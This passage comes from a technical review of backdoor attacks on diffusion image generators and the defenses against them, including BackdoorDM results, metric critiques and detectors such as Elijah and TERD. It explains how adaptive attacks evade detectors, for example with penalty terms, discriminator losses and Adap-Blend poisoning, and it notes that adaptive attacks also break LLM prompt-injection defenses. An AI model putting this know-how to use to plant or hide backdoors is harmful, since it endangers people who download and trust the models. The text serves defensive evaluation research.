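Elijah's results varied far more. Lin and colleagues measured how much Elijah raised the MSE between the triggered images and the target, where a larger rise means a better defense. The rises are hard to compare directly because the attacks started with different MSEs. The last column below gives each rise as a share of the largest possible rise, assuming a completely failed backdoor has an MSE of about 0.36.

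| Attack | MSE before Elijah | Rise in MSE | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | 0.34 | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | 0.13 | 39% |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | 0.04 | 14% |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 0.00 | 0% |

Elijah disabled BadDiffusion, weakened VillanDiffusion and did little or nothing to the other two. The 0.36 is an estimate, but any plausible value would give the same order. Without success rates, we can't tell how Elijah weakened VillanDiffusion. It could have stopped about two in five triggered images or blurred all of them.

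Elijah's failure on InviBackdoor could have happened at any of several stages. Elijah first searches for a trigger, then uses the result to decide whether the model has a backdoor, and retrains the model only if it detects a backdoor. A rise of zero could mean that Elijah wrongly declared the model clean and left it unchanged, or that it correctly flagged the model but retrained it against the wrong trigger. The first case is worse for users, because a clean verdict encourages them to trust the model. A defense with several stages should therefore have a separate score for each stage.

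TERD and Elijah both reconstruct triggers, but on TrojDiff, TERD detected triggered noise perfectly while Elijah was nearly useless at removing the backdoor. These results are compatible because a detector needs only a rough idea of the trigger to separate triggered noise from plain noise, whereas retraining against a rough reconstruction may leave the model's response to the real trigger intact. Someone running a service could protect it from TrojDiff by screening the noise with TERD, but the benchmark has no adequate tool for cleaning the model before passing it on.

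### Defenses against text triggers

Textual perturbation relies on most text triggers needing an exact match. Replacing a word with a synonym removes any Cyrillic o in it, and changing "beautiful cat" to "lovely cat" means the trigger no longer matches. The defender doesn't need access to the model's weights or knowledge of the trigger.

It works only if it changes the trigger. If a program changes $k$ of the $n$ words in a prompt at random and the trigger is a single word, the chance of changing the trigger is $k/n$. Changing three words in a prompt of twelve would leave the trigger intact three times out of four. Changing all twelve would remove it, but the picture might then differ from what the user wanted. A fair test has to report both how often the trigger is removed and how well the picture still matches the original prompt, for the same number of changed words.

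The technique's developers found it effective against the leading attacks with little loss of image quality. Lin and colleagues, however, judged that both textual perturbation and T2IShield had limited success against backdoors whose target is a fixed image, and they concluded that the field still needs an effective defense.

Later results for PEPPER, a more elaborate method of the same kind, show how much the outcome depends on the attack. PEPPER rewrites the prompt in very different words that describe a similar scene, and it adds unobtrusive details. Wizwand, a site that collects published scores, has a page titled *Backdoor Defense on COCO long prompts (EE attack)*, where "EE" presumably stands for EvilEdit. With PEPPER in place, GPT found the target in 5% of the pictures for the trigger "beautiful cat" and in 1% for "mb pen".

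A companion page, Wizwand's *Backdoor Defense on COCO long prompts VD attack*, lists results for three triggers used in what is probably VillanDiffusion. With PEPPER applied, the attack success rate was 3% for "sks", 12% for "[V]" and 73% for "latte coffee". One likely reason is that a rewritten prompt can drop "sks", which means nothing, but has to keep coffee in some form because it looks like part of the request.

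Neither page gives the success rate without a defense. This is a serious gap because both tests used long prompts, which weaken some backdoors considerably. If EvilEdit had succeeded in only 10% of these cases without a defense, a reduction to 5% would be modest.

### The zeros in the T2IShield table

An early version of the BackdoorDM paper reports how much the T2IShield defense changed ASR, PSR and ACC for object-replacement attacks. Every change equals the undefended score with a minus sign. Read literally, the table means that all three scores fell to zero for every attack.

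An ASR of zero would be excellent by itself, but an ACC of zero means that no image made from an ordinary prompt contained anything the user had asked for, and a PSR of zero means the same for triggered prompts. A generator that produced only black images would get the same scores, as would one that refused every request, if the evaluation script counted each refusal as a "no".

T2IShield does not normally have such an effect. On the Wizwand page for the attack that is presumably EvilEdit, the models protected by T2IShield had FIDs of 22.8 and 24.4, close to the range of about 18 to 21 that Lin and colleagues measured for several undefended backdoored models. The comparison is rough because the tests used different prompts, but a model that had stopped following prompts altogether would be unlikely to score this close. On the page for VillanDiffusion, attack success rates with T2IShield ranged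 from 30% to 95%.

Tests of its two detectors, FTT and CDA, also make a success rate of zero implausible. Zhai (2025) ran both on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On EvilEdit, FTT had an AUC of 54.6% and CDA 57.3%, barely better than guessing. On BadT2I, AUCs ranged from 50.9% to 62.8%, depending on the detector and the trigger. Both detectors did much better on VillanDiffusion, with AUCs between 80.0% and 99.5%, and on the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, with AUCs of 98.8% and 96.8%. On Rickrolling's style version, they reached only 55.5% and 73.0%.

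These figures limit what a detection-based defense can do. If a detector catches every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of $x$, its ROC curve has a height of 1 from $x$ to 1, so the area under it is at least $1-x$. CDA would therefore have to flag at least 43% of clean prompts to catch every EvilEdit prompt. T2IShield could have reduced EvilEdit's success rate to zero by blocking nearly half of all clean prompts, or by editing the model without relying on detection. Neither would explain why ACC fell to exactly zero for every attack.

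Most likely, the scores after the defense were missing. A script that treats an empty result as zero and then subtracts the undefended score would produce exactly this pattern. AlphaNeural's copy of the model card lists scores only for attacks, so it can't be used to check the table. Lin and colleagues have since revised the paper, and anyone who wants to cite the figures should check the conference version and rerun the defense on the released models. Until that is done, the table isn't evidence that T2IShield either stops object replacement or destroys the generator.

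### Attack metrics in a defense table

The T2IShield table also counts a fall in PSR as a success for the defense. This reverses the attack tables, where a high PSR is good for the attacker. But a good defense should remove the target and leave the rest of the picture as requested, because a user whose prompt contains a trigger by accident still wants that content.

Rickrolling's object attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows the problem. It has an ASR of 96.8%, a PSR of 5.5% and an ACC of 83.4%. Suppose one defense restores the clean model exactly and another makes every picture black. If the clean model draws about 92% of the requested surroundings, the changes in percentage points would be as follows.

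| Defense | Change in ASR | Change in PSR | Change in ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the clean model | about −97 | about +86 | about 0 |
| Makes every picture black | −97 | −5.5 | −83 |

If a fall in PSR counts as an improvement, the second defense's black pictures score 92 points better on that metric. ACC would show the damage here, but only because the second defense also ruins ordinary pictures. A defense that blackened only the triggered pictures would score better than the perfect defense on PSR and the same on ACC.

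A defense should raise PSR or keep it high. But a high PSR doesn't mean the user got the right picture, because PSR ignores the replaced object. If a defense turned the unwanted cat into a chair, ASR would be zero and PSR could be perfect, even though the dog was still missing.

Research on classifiers solved this problem with an additional metric. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoored image classifiers from 2022, reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that a defended classifier puts in their true category. For a generator, the equivalent is the share of triggered pictures that show the object the user asked for. If that share is $r_0$ for the backdoored model, $r_1$ after the defense and $r_c$ for a clean model with the same prompts, the defense has recovered

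$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_c-r_0}$$

of what the backdoor took away. With dogs in 30% of the pictures before the defense, 80% afterward and 95% for a clean model, the recovery is 50 points out of 65, or 77%. GPT-4o already answers questions of this kind for ACC, so the benchmark could add the metric with a small change to its instructions.

The same reasoning applies to Elijah and the fixed-image attacks. A rise in MSE shows that the triggered images no longer match the target, but a ruined model would produce the same rise. Measuring FID on images generated from triggered noise, before and after the defense, would show whether the model was generating normal images again.

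### What the benchmark leaves out

BackdoorDM tests defenses against published attacks that were mostly not designed to evade them. TERD's perfect score is evidence that it recognizes three known attacks, but little evidence that it would stop an attacker who had read the TERD paper and chosen a trigger to evade it. The nine attacks do not include UIBDiffusion, whose developers claim that it evades both Elijah and TERD.

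The models are also old. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 date from 2022, and later generators often use more than one text encoder and a transformer in place of the older denoising network. A detector that uses the cross-attention maps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have no direct counterpart in these newer models. The unified loss also does not cover every diffusion model, because its noise-backdoor term assumes that the input is Gaussian noise. Qin, Yang and colleagues point out in *MixBridge* that earlier formulations of backdoor attacks make this assumption. They plant several backdoors in bridge models, which can start from an ordinary picture instead.

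BackdoorDM includes only four of the many defenses the field has produced. It omits UFID, Dynamic Attention Analysis, and NaviT2I (Zhai, 2025, *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*), as well as trivial baselines such as clipping or changing the sampler.

A shared benchmark could help explain why NaviT2I's results differ between tests. In its developers' own tests, NaviT2I had an AUC of 99.7% on a personalization backdoor. Wizwand's page *Backdoor Detection on MS-COCO PersonalBKDDream v1.4 (test)* lists its AUC on a personalization backdoor as 65.8%, below the 68.7% of T2IShield's CDA and the 81.3% of TNC-Detect, a detector from February 2026. The two tests used different captions and versions of Stable Diffusion. The first backdoor also seems to have used textual inversion and the second DreamBooth. BackdoorDM contains both techniques, so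 running NaviT2I on its models would help show whether the technique explains the gap.

BackdoorBench and its counterpart for language models cover defenses more extensively than BackdoorDM does. BackdoorBench started with 8 attacks and 9 defenses and tested every attack against every defense on several datasets, networks and poisoning ratios. Testing all these combinations shows whether a defense works only under the conditions its developers chose. This is easier with classifiers, which have one kind of target and take far less computing to train and test. With generators, each combination may require thousands of images and as many queries to a judge.

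*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers language models that write open-ended text, for which success is also harder to define than for a classifier. Its defense toolkit, added in May 2025 after the first release, has seven techniques, nearly twice as many as BackdoorDM. BackdoorDM could grow in the same way, since its code and models are public.

Adding more defenses to BackdoorDM would not fix its narrow choice of attack settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) note that detectors have high accuracy on standard benchmarks but may not recognize backdoors in practice, so they varied how an attacker plants the backdoor and tested the detectors again. BackdoorDM varies the poisoning ratio for three attacks, but a comparable test of its defenses would also vary the trigger, the training time and the strength of the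 utility term.

New attack papers still don't have to use BackdoorDM's metrics. *BadRSSD* (Wang, 2026) reports clean accuracy, backdoor accuracy and ASR. Backdoor accuracy and ASR both measure how reliably triggered inputs produce what the attacker wanted. Unlike PSR, neither measures how much of the user's content survives. Comparing BadRSSD with the attacks in BackdoorDM would require running them all again with the same judge.

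## What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it will face. BackdoorDM provides little evidence about such attacks. Some papers also call an older attack adaptive if it was built to evade a different defense, so the term needs an exact definition.

### What the word covers

The usual definition of an adaptive attack comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that is built after the defense is completely specified, by an attacker who exploits knowledge of that defense and is limited only by the threat model. The threat model is the defender's list of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

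The threat model matters because any defense fails if the attacker can ignore its assumptions. Suppose researchers claim that their detector finds triggers in the starting noise. Evading it with a trigger in the prompt shows that the detector has a narrow use, but doesn't refute their claim. For the same reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers who attack a defense to stay within its stated threat model.

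An attack isn't adaptive just because the detector's developers had never seen it or because it is hard for people to see. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested SPECTRE, a method that searches a classifier's internal activations for signs of poisoned training images. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image from one of the attacks, ISSBA, even though ISSBA's trigger is invisible and differs from image to image.

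*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, reports that WaNet is hard to notice in the picture but leaves clear traces in the activations. Adap-Blend, one of Qi and colleagues' attacks, is easier to notice in the picture but leaves fainter traces in the activations. A detector may therefore still find InviBackdoor and UIBDiffusion, even though their triggers are faint.

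An attack can also escape a detector by accident. BadT2I came out in 2023 and T2IShield in 2024, so BadT2I's developers can't have designed it to evade T2IShield. Yet in Zhai's tests, T2IShield's two detectors did little better than guessing on BadT2I. This is a serious failure because the attack wasn't designed to evade them, but it doesn't show how much better an attack that was designed to do so would perform.

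### Four levels of preparation

Attackers can prepare for a detector to different degrees, and the table separates four levels.

| Level | What the attacker used | What it shows if the detector still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen attack | Nothing about the detector, whose developers did not tune it on this attack | It recognizes more than the attacks its developers knew |
| 2. Attack tuned against a similar detector | A different detector that relies on a related signal | Evading the other detector is not enough to evade this one |
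| 3. Attack optimized against the detector itself | The detector's own method and score | It withstood at least one informed attempt |
| 4. Attack revised after the defender responds | The detector as it stands after the defender's changes | The changes do more than block the previous attack |

An attack's level depends on how it was built, not on which detectors it evades. This applies to UIBDiffusion and IBA as well.

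*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) reports tests at levels 2 and 3. The defense swaps parts between models, following a plan found by a search program. For level 2, its developers used Adap-Patch, another attack by Qi and colleagues, built to evade other defenses. For level 3, they simulated an attacker who knows one plan and trains the backdoor to survive it. They then reran the search with different random seeds, and the new plans still weakened the backdoor.

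However, an attacker who knows the search program could run it many times and train against all the resulting plans. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a similar case, in which a defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers had said that attacking the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradients over those choices reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

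Level 4 follows from the same work's rule that an adaptive attack must account for any change to the defense. The work compares a final adaptive attack to a test set. Developers who keep adjusting a detector until it catches a particular attack have in effect trained on that attack, and they need a new attack to measure how well the detector works.

The levels describe how much the attacker knows, so a careless attack at level 3 may be easier to catch than a good one at level 2. A defense that passes a hard test may still fail an easy one. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, a simple attack that uses a visible patch, succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defense.

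### A toy example

Suppose a detector gives each input a score and flags any score below a threshold. Scores for clean inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The defender accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, which puts the threshold at 7.67. If the attacker ignores the detector, triggered inputs score around 4 with the same spread, and the detector catches nearly all of them.

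An attacker who knows how the score works can add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+\mathcal L_{\text{utility}}+\lambda\,(\mu-10)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of triggered inputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much stealth counts. Suppose that moving the score away from its natural value of 4 raises the first two terms by $(\mu-4)^2$. The total loss is then lowest at

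$$\mu=\frac{4+10\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The table shows the result for four values of $\lambda$. The detection rates follow from the normal distribution, but the ASRs are invented to illustrate a backdoor that weakens as the penalty grows.

| $\lambda$ | Average triggered score | Detection rate | ASR | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.0 | 75% | 95% | 24% |
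| 3 | 8.5 | 20% | 85% | 68% |
| 9 | 9.4 | 4% | 60% | 57% |

The attacker does best with $\lambda=3$, even though $\lambda=9$ gives a lower detection rate. Seeing this requires both the detection rate and the ASR, so the last column multiplies the ASR by the share of inputs that escape detection. This assumes that success and detection are independent, but an input that barely activates the backdoor probably also leaves little for the detector to find. An evaluator should therefore count directly how many triggered inputs both produce the target and pass the detector.

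The penalty can also reduce utility. If the network can't raise triggered scores without changing how it handles ordinary prompts, the damage should show up in FID, LPIPS or ACC.

How much attack success an attacker must give up to evade a detector depends on what the detector measures. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and the large model accepts or rejects it. An active backdoor changes the acceptance rate by pulling the large model's output away from its normal behavior. *SpecGuard* also tests a backdoor trained against the same draft model that the detector uses. With a small penalty, the backdoor remained fully effective, but the detector's AUC was still 0.92. Larger penalties brought detection closer to chance, but ASR fell to 23%, then 6%, then 0%. The detector measures the change in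 behavior that the attacker wants, so hiding that change also removes the backdoor. If a detector measures only a side effect of the backdoor, the attacker may be able to suppress that side effect with little loss of ASR.

### Why overshooting fails

An attacker might use a cruder penalty that rewards high triggered scores without limit, pushing their average to 14. The one-sided detector would flag none of these inputs, but the defender could also flag unusually high scores. With the same 1% false alarm rate split equally between the two sides, the limits are 7.42 and 12.58, and the detector catches 92% of the overshooting inputs. The two-sided test is weaker against an attacker who stops short of the clean range. At an average score of 7, it catches 66% of inputs, while the one-sided test catches 75%.

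Neither test works if the triggered scores have the same distribution as the clean ones, because any threshold then flags equal shares of both. If the attacker matches the average but the triggered scores vary much less than the clean ones, no single score looks unusual, but a hundred together might.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a case of this problem. A detector added random noise to an image and flagged it if the classifier's scores changed in an unusual way. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Standard attacks were easy to catch because some made the classifier's confidence abnormally high and others left the image close to being classified differently.

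Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until the classifier gave both images nearly the same scores. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the random noise, detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false alarm rate.

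### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Researchers studying adversarial examples learned early that a defense can look strong simply because nobody has attacked it properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and circumvented seven.

A year later, Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, applied the idea to backdoored classifiers. Many detectors relied on the classifier's latent representation of an image, the vector of activations in one of its late layers. Images with a trigger tended to form a separate group there. Tan and Shokri trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two groups apart, and trained the classifier to make the discriminator fail. If $D$ is the discriminator's loss, the classifier minimizes

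$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}-\lambda D$$

so it has to give triggered images the target label while making their representations look like those of clean images.

The tests covered two kinds of data and two network designs. The spectral signatures defense removes training images whose representations deviate most along the main direction of variation. After filtering and retraining, an ordinary backdoor succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases, and the adaptive one in 90% to 97%. Activation clustering splits the representations into two clusters and discards one. Against this defense, the ordinary backdoor succeeded in at most 1.9% of cases, and the adaptive one in 74% to 96%.

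Tan and Shokri also built a version of their attack to evade one particular defense, which removes the neurons that respond most differently to triggered images. This attack shrank the activations of those neurons, so the defense removed useful neurons instead and the backdoor's success rate rose. The version with the discriminator needed 1,000 rounds of training to resist this defense, compared with 30 for the two filters. Even after that training, the defense could remove the backdoor, but only by reducing accuracy to about 20%.

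The attack assumes that the attacker controls training, so it doesn't show that filtering fails when the defender trains the classifier on data from strangers. It fits downloaded image generators better, since the attacker usually trains their weights. *PiDAn* (2022) tested a later defense against the same attack with increasing values of $\lambda$. The attack's discriminator wasn't trained on PiDAn's score, so this was a level 2 test.

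Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that testing a defense against an adaptive attack wasn't enough to establish that it was robust. By then, nearly all adversarial-example defenses were tested this way, up from almost none in 2017. The team selected thirteen recent defenses, most of which had passed such a test, and circumvented all of them.

A common fault was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without changing it for the new one. Another was to give up too soon, as with a defense that made gradients almost useless, which its developers tested with at most 40 attack steps. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of each image, accuracy fell from the claimed 50% to 0.16%.

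### Hiding a backdoor through the data alone

Unlike Tan and Shokri's attacker, the one Qi and colleagues describe can alter a few training images but has no control over training. In Adap-Blend, the attacker blends a faint trigger into 300 images, gives half of them the target label and leaves the other half correctly labeled. Because of the correct labels, the network can't rely on the trigger alone and must also use the rest of the image. As a result, the representations of triggered images lie closer to those of clean ones.

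The correct labels also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker cuts the trigger into 16 pieces, blends a random half of them into each training image at reduced strength, and saves the complete trigger for the actual attack. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images for six earlier attacks, but only 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch.

Qi and colleagues also varied the number of correctly labeled images while keeping the number with the target label at 150. Adding correctly labeled images has an effect similar to increasing $\lambda$.

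| Correctly labeled images | ASR without a defense | Poisoned images removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

As in the toy example, the attacker does best with an intermediate number of correctly labeled images. With 200, SPECTRE already finds no poisoned images, so adding more only weakens the backdoor. Gaps of about 5 points in the last column probably reflect chance differences between training runs, since SPECTRE's removal of a few clean images can't really raise ASR.

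Unlike SpecGuard's acceptance rate, the separation between clean and triggered representations was largely a side effect of the attack. The attacker could remove it and still make the classifier give the wrong label, with some loss of attack success rate (ASR). However, the attacks became much easier to detect with about 1,000 poisoned images.

### Where these lessons stand

Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *TED-LaST* that Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch also evade TED, which tracks how an image's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer. They revised TED to give more weight to informative layers, and report precision above 90% and F1 above 85% on both attacks. They then tried a stronger attack in which the same trigger can lead to several target classes. This attack falls short of level 4 because its training loss has no term aimed at the revised score.

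Hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector can leave it exposed to another. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that common stealthy attacks fail against defenses that examine a model's weights. It introduces Grond, an attack that limits weight changes during training and also gets past those defenses.

The problem that Tramèr and colleagues described has reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

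Adaptive attacks sometimes fail. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defense that exploits networks' tendency to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. An adaptive attack that slowed the learning of poisoned images had an attack success rate of 99.99% on an undefended classifier, but 0% with the defense. However, the defense's developers designed the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues' experience suggests waiting for an independent attempt.

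Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers they counted consider an adaptive attacker. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. This contradicts what they write in their introduction, that researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers. The count is more reliable than the remark, but it doesn't show how many of the tests were good.

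### Is a prepared attacker realistic?

A defender could reasonably argue that tests at level 3 exaggerate the danger, because someone who uploads a backdoored generator can't know who will download it or which detector they will use. Building an attack around one detector also takes time and skill, and a less careful attacker may not try.

Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Detectors rarely stay secret in any case. Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the papers they reviewed came with source code. The attacker in this setting also trained or altered the model, so they have its weights and can run every published detector on it before uploading it.

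Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep some information secret, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A private threshold is easy to replace, but it may not meet the second condition. If a service visibly refuses flagged prompts, an attacker can keep trying prompts to learn what gets through. Even a threshold that stays secret offers no protection if triggered and clean prompts have the same distribution of scores.

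*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's commercial Gemini models, predicts that attackers who know about a deployed defense will optimize against it. The prediction concerns prompt injection and is not evidence of backdoors found in the wild, but backdoor attackers have the same incentive to evade known defenses.

The skill needed to build an adaptive attack is also falling. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published adversarial-example defenses on their own, a task it considers hard but feasible. In *Claudini* (2026), such agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that any new defense should at least withstand attacks found this way. These studies did not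 plant backdoors in image generators, but tuning a penalty against a published score is a similarly well-defined task.

The objection holds in one respect. An attacker who alters an image at test time can respond to whatever defense is in place, but a backdoor in downloaded weights is fixed at upload. The attacker couldn't have optimized it against a detector released later, so tests at levels 1 and 2 are the relevant ones for models uploaded before the detector. The defender keeps this advantage only until the attacker uploads a new version.

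## Detectors that reconstruct a noise trigger, and the triggers they miss

A trigger in the starting noise leaves a trace in the network's predictions. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion each search for a pattern that produces this trace, then use the result to decide whether the model has a backdoor. The search works well when the trigger is a grey box or a small stop sign. It often fails for busier images, and it finds nothing if the attacker puts the trigger elsewhere.

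### The trace that a noise trigger leaves

A trigger $r$ shifts the mean of the starting noise from zero to $r$, and BadDiffusion trains the network to correct for this shift. For a poisoned image with noise $\epsilon$, the correct output becomes

$$\epsilon+d(t)\,r,\qquad d(t)=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single noising step and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to step $t$. In the standard noise schedule, $\alpha_t$ is 0.98 at the noisiest step, so $d$ is about 0.50. If a defender ran the first denoising step on many samples of triggered noise and averaged the outputs, the result would be close to half the trigger.

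With a classifier, a defender can try every label as the attacker's target and look for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to other images. A generator has no list of labels to try, but the relation above contains only the trigger, so the defender can search for the trigger without knowing the target.

### Elijah looks at the first denoising step

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, proposed what they call the first framework for detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. Elijah starts from a random pattern $\tau$ and adjusts it to reduce

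$$\left\lVert\,\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\!\left[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\right\rVert,\qquad\lambda=0.5$$

Here $M$ is the network, $T$ is the first denoising step, and the average runs over random noise. An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and kept 0.5 because it gave the best detection. Mo and colleagues describe 0.5 as a compromise between 1, their value for BadDiffusion, and 0, their value for TrojDiff. However, their formula for BadDiffusion gives 0.50 with the standard schedule, so the value used in Elijah fits that attack almost exactly.

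A simplified calculation shows why the search should end differently on a clean model. The input at step $T$ is almost pure noise, so a clean network's best estimate of the noise is nearly a copy of its input. If the network also copies shifted noise, its average output is $\tau$ rather than half of $\tau$, so the error is zero only when $\tau$ is zero. TrojDiff is a harder case because it changes the sampler to handle the trigger. The network's average output at the true trigger is therefore zero, and Elijah's objective has its minimum at some other pattern.

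Elijah then adds the reconstructed pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 images and calculates a uniformity score, the average distance between pairs of images:

$$S=\mathbb E_{i\neq j}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

Despite its name, Elijah's uniformity score is low when the images are alike. Elijah also measures total variation, which is high when neighboring pixels differ sharply, as in a noisy image. A backdoored model should produce the same noise-free target image every time and score low on both measures. A clean model should produce varied and often damaged images, because it never learned to denoise shifted noise.

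An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. They trained a classifier on the two scores, using clean models and models backdoored by a different attack from the one being tested. Its accuracy was 100% on BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion and 98.4% on TrojDiff. Thresholds set using only clean models gave accuracies between 92% and 100%. Elijah detected white-square triggers from 3 to 9 pixels wide, and BadDiffusion backdoors with poisoning ratios from 5% to 90%.

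Two later teams got much worse results with Elijah. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with the attacks' usual triggers. The last row comes from *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, which presents the 2025 version of PureDiffusion.

| Tested by | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 52% caught, 0% false alarms | 100% caught, 100% false alarms | 62% caught, 97% false alarms |
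| *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* | 89% caught, 53% false alarms | 43% caught, 13% false alarms | 12% caught, 40% false alarms |

On VillanDiffusion, both teams found that Elijah flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. Both teams were promoting a competing method, but that alone seems unlikely to explain errors in opposite directions. The final classifier is a more likely cause. An and colleagues trained it on about 120 clean models, and a classifier trained on fewer models or on other attacks could put the boundary in a very different place. Elijah's published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work when set up from scratch.

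### What Elijah's removal and adaptive tests show

Elijah removes a backdoor by retraining the network so that its output on noise containing the reconstructed trigger matches a frozen copy's output on the same noise without the trigger. After 20 updates, the original trigger no longer worked. But when An and colleagues searched again, they found another pattern that still made the model produce the target. A backdoor can therefore respond to a family of patterns, and blocking one may leave others active.

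An and colleagues solved this by adding ordinary training on clean images, either real or generated by the backdoored model. In their tests, removal then reduced ASR by 96 to 100 percentage points, while FID rose by 3% on average. However, they measured ASR with the original trigger. A stronger test would search every repaired model for new triggers and measure the ASR of any it found. BackdoorDM's weaker results for Elijah on three of four attacks make such a test more important.

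The paper also describes two attacks by someone who knows how Elijah works. One added Elijah's removal objective to the attacker's training loss. The other planted the shift only from the second denoising step on, because Elijah examines only the first. An and colleagues report that neither attack planted a working backdoor.

The first attack's failure is unsurprising, because it trained the network both to treat triggered noise differently from plain noise and to treat them alike. An attacker would instead look for a penalty weak enough to keep the backdoor but strong enough to mislead the search. The paper doesn't report ASR or detection rates for different penalty strengths, so it doesn't show whether such a penalty exists. The second attack is more informative, since it suggests that an attacker can't simply leave out the step that Elijah inspects.

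### TERD cancels what the defender does not know

Mo and colleagues wanted a search that did not depend on guessing $\lambda$. They write the noised image in all three attacks as

$$x_t=a(t)\,x_0+b(t)\,\epsilon+c(t)\,r$$

and the network's correct output as $\epsilon+d(t)\,r$. The defender knows $a$ and $b$ from the ordinary noising process, but $c$ and $d$ depend on the attack. TERD gets around this by using two noise samples, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, with the same trigger and step. Subtracting the noise from the network's output should leave $d(t)\,r$ in both cases, so the difference between the two remainders should be zero, whatever $d$ is. The search therefore minimizes

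$$\left\lVert\left[F(x_t(\epsilon_1,r),t)-\epsilon_1\right]-\left[F(x_t(\epsilon_2,r),t)-\epsilon_2\right]\right\rVert-\lambda\lVert r\rVert$$

where $F$ is the network and $\lambda$ is now a small weight that rewards longer patterns. Without that reward, the search could settle on no trigger at all, because a good network also predicts the noise correctly for plain inputs. Mo and colleagues show that a perfectly trained backdoor makes the first term zero at the true trigger. The reverse doesn't follow, so a pattern that makes it zero need not be the trigger.

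The formula for $x_t$ also contains the target image $x_0$, which the defender doesn't know. TERD deals with this in two stages:

1. In the estimation stage, it uses only the noisiest steps, where almost nothing of the target remains, and puts random noise in the target's place. Mo and colleagues prove that the divergence between the true and substitute distributions can only shrink as the process adds noise.
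2. In the refinement stage, it generates an image from the rough trigger in 10 fast steps and treats that image as the target. It then improves the trigger using both the noisiest and the cleanest steps.

TERD's accuracy depends on both of its stages. With estimation alone, it recognized only 33% of clean models and 89% of backdoored ones. With refinement alone, it recognized all the clean models but only 78% of the backdoored ones.

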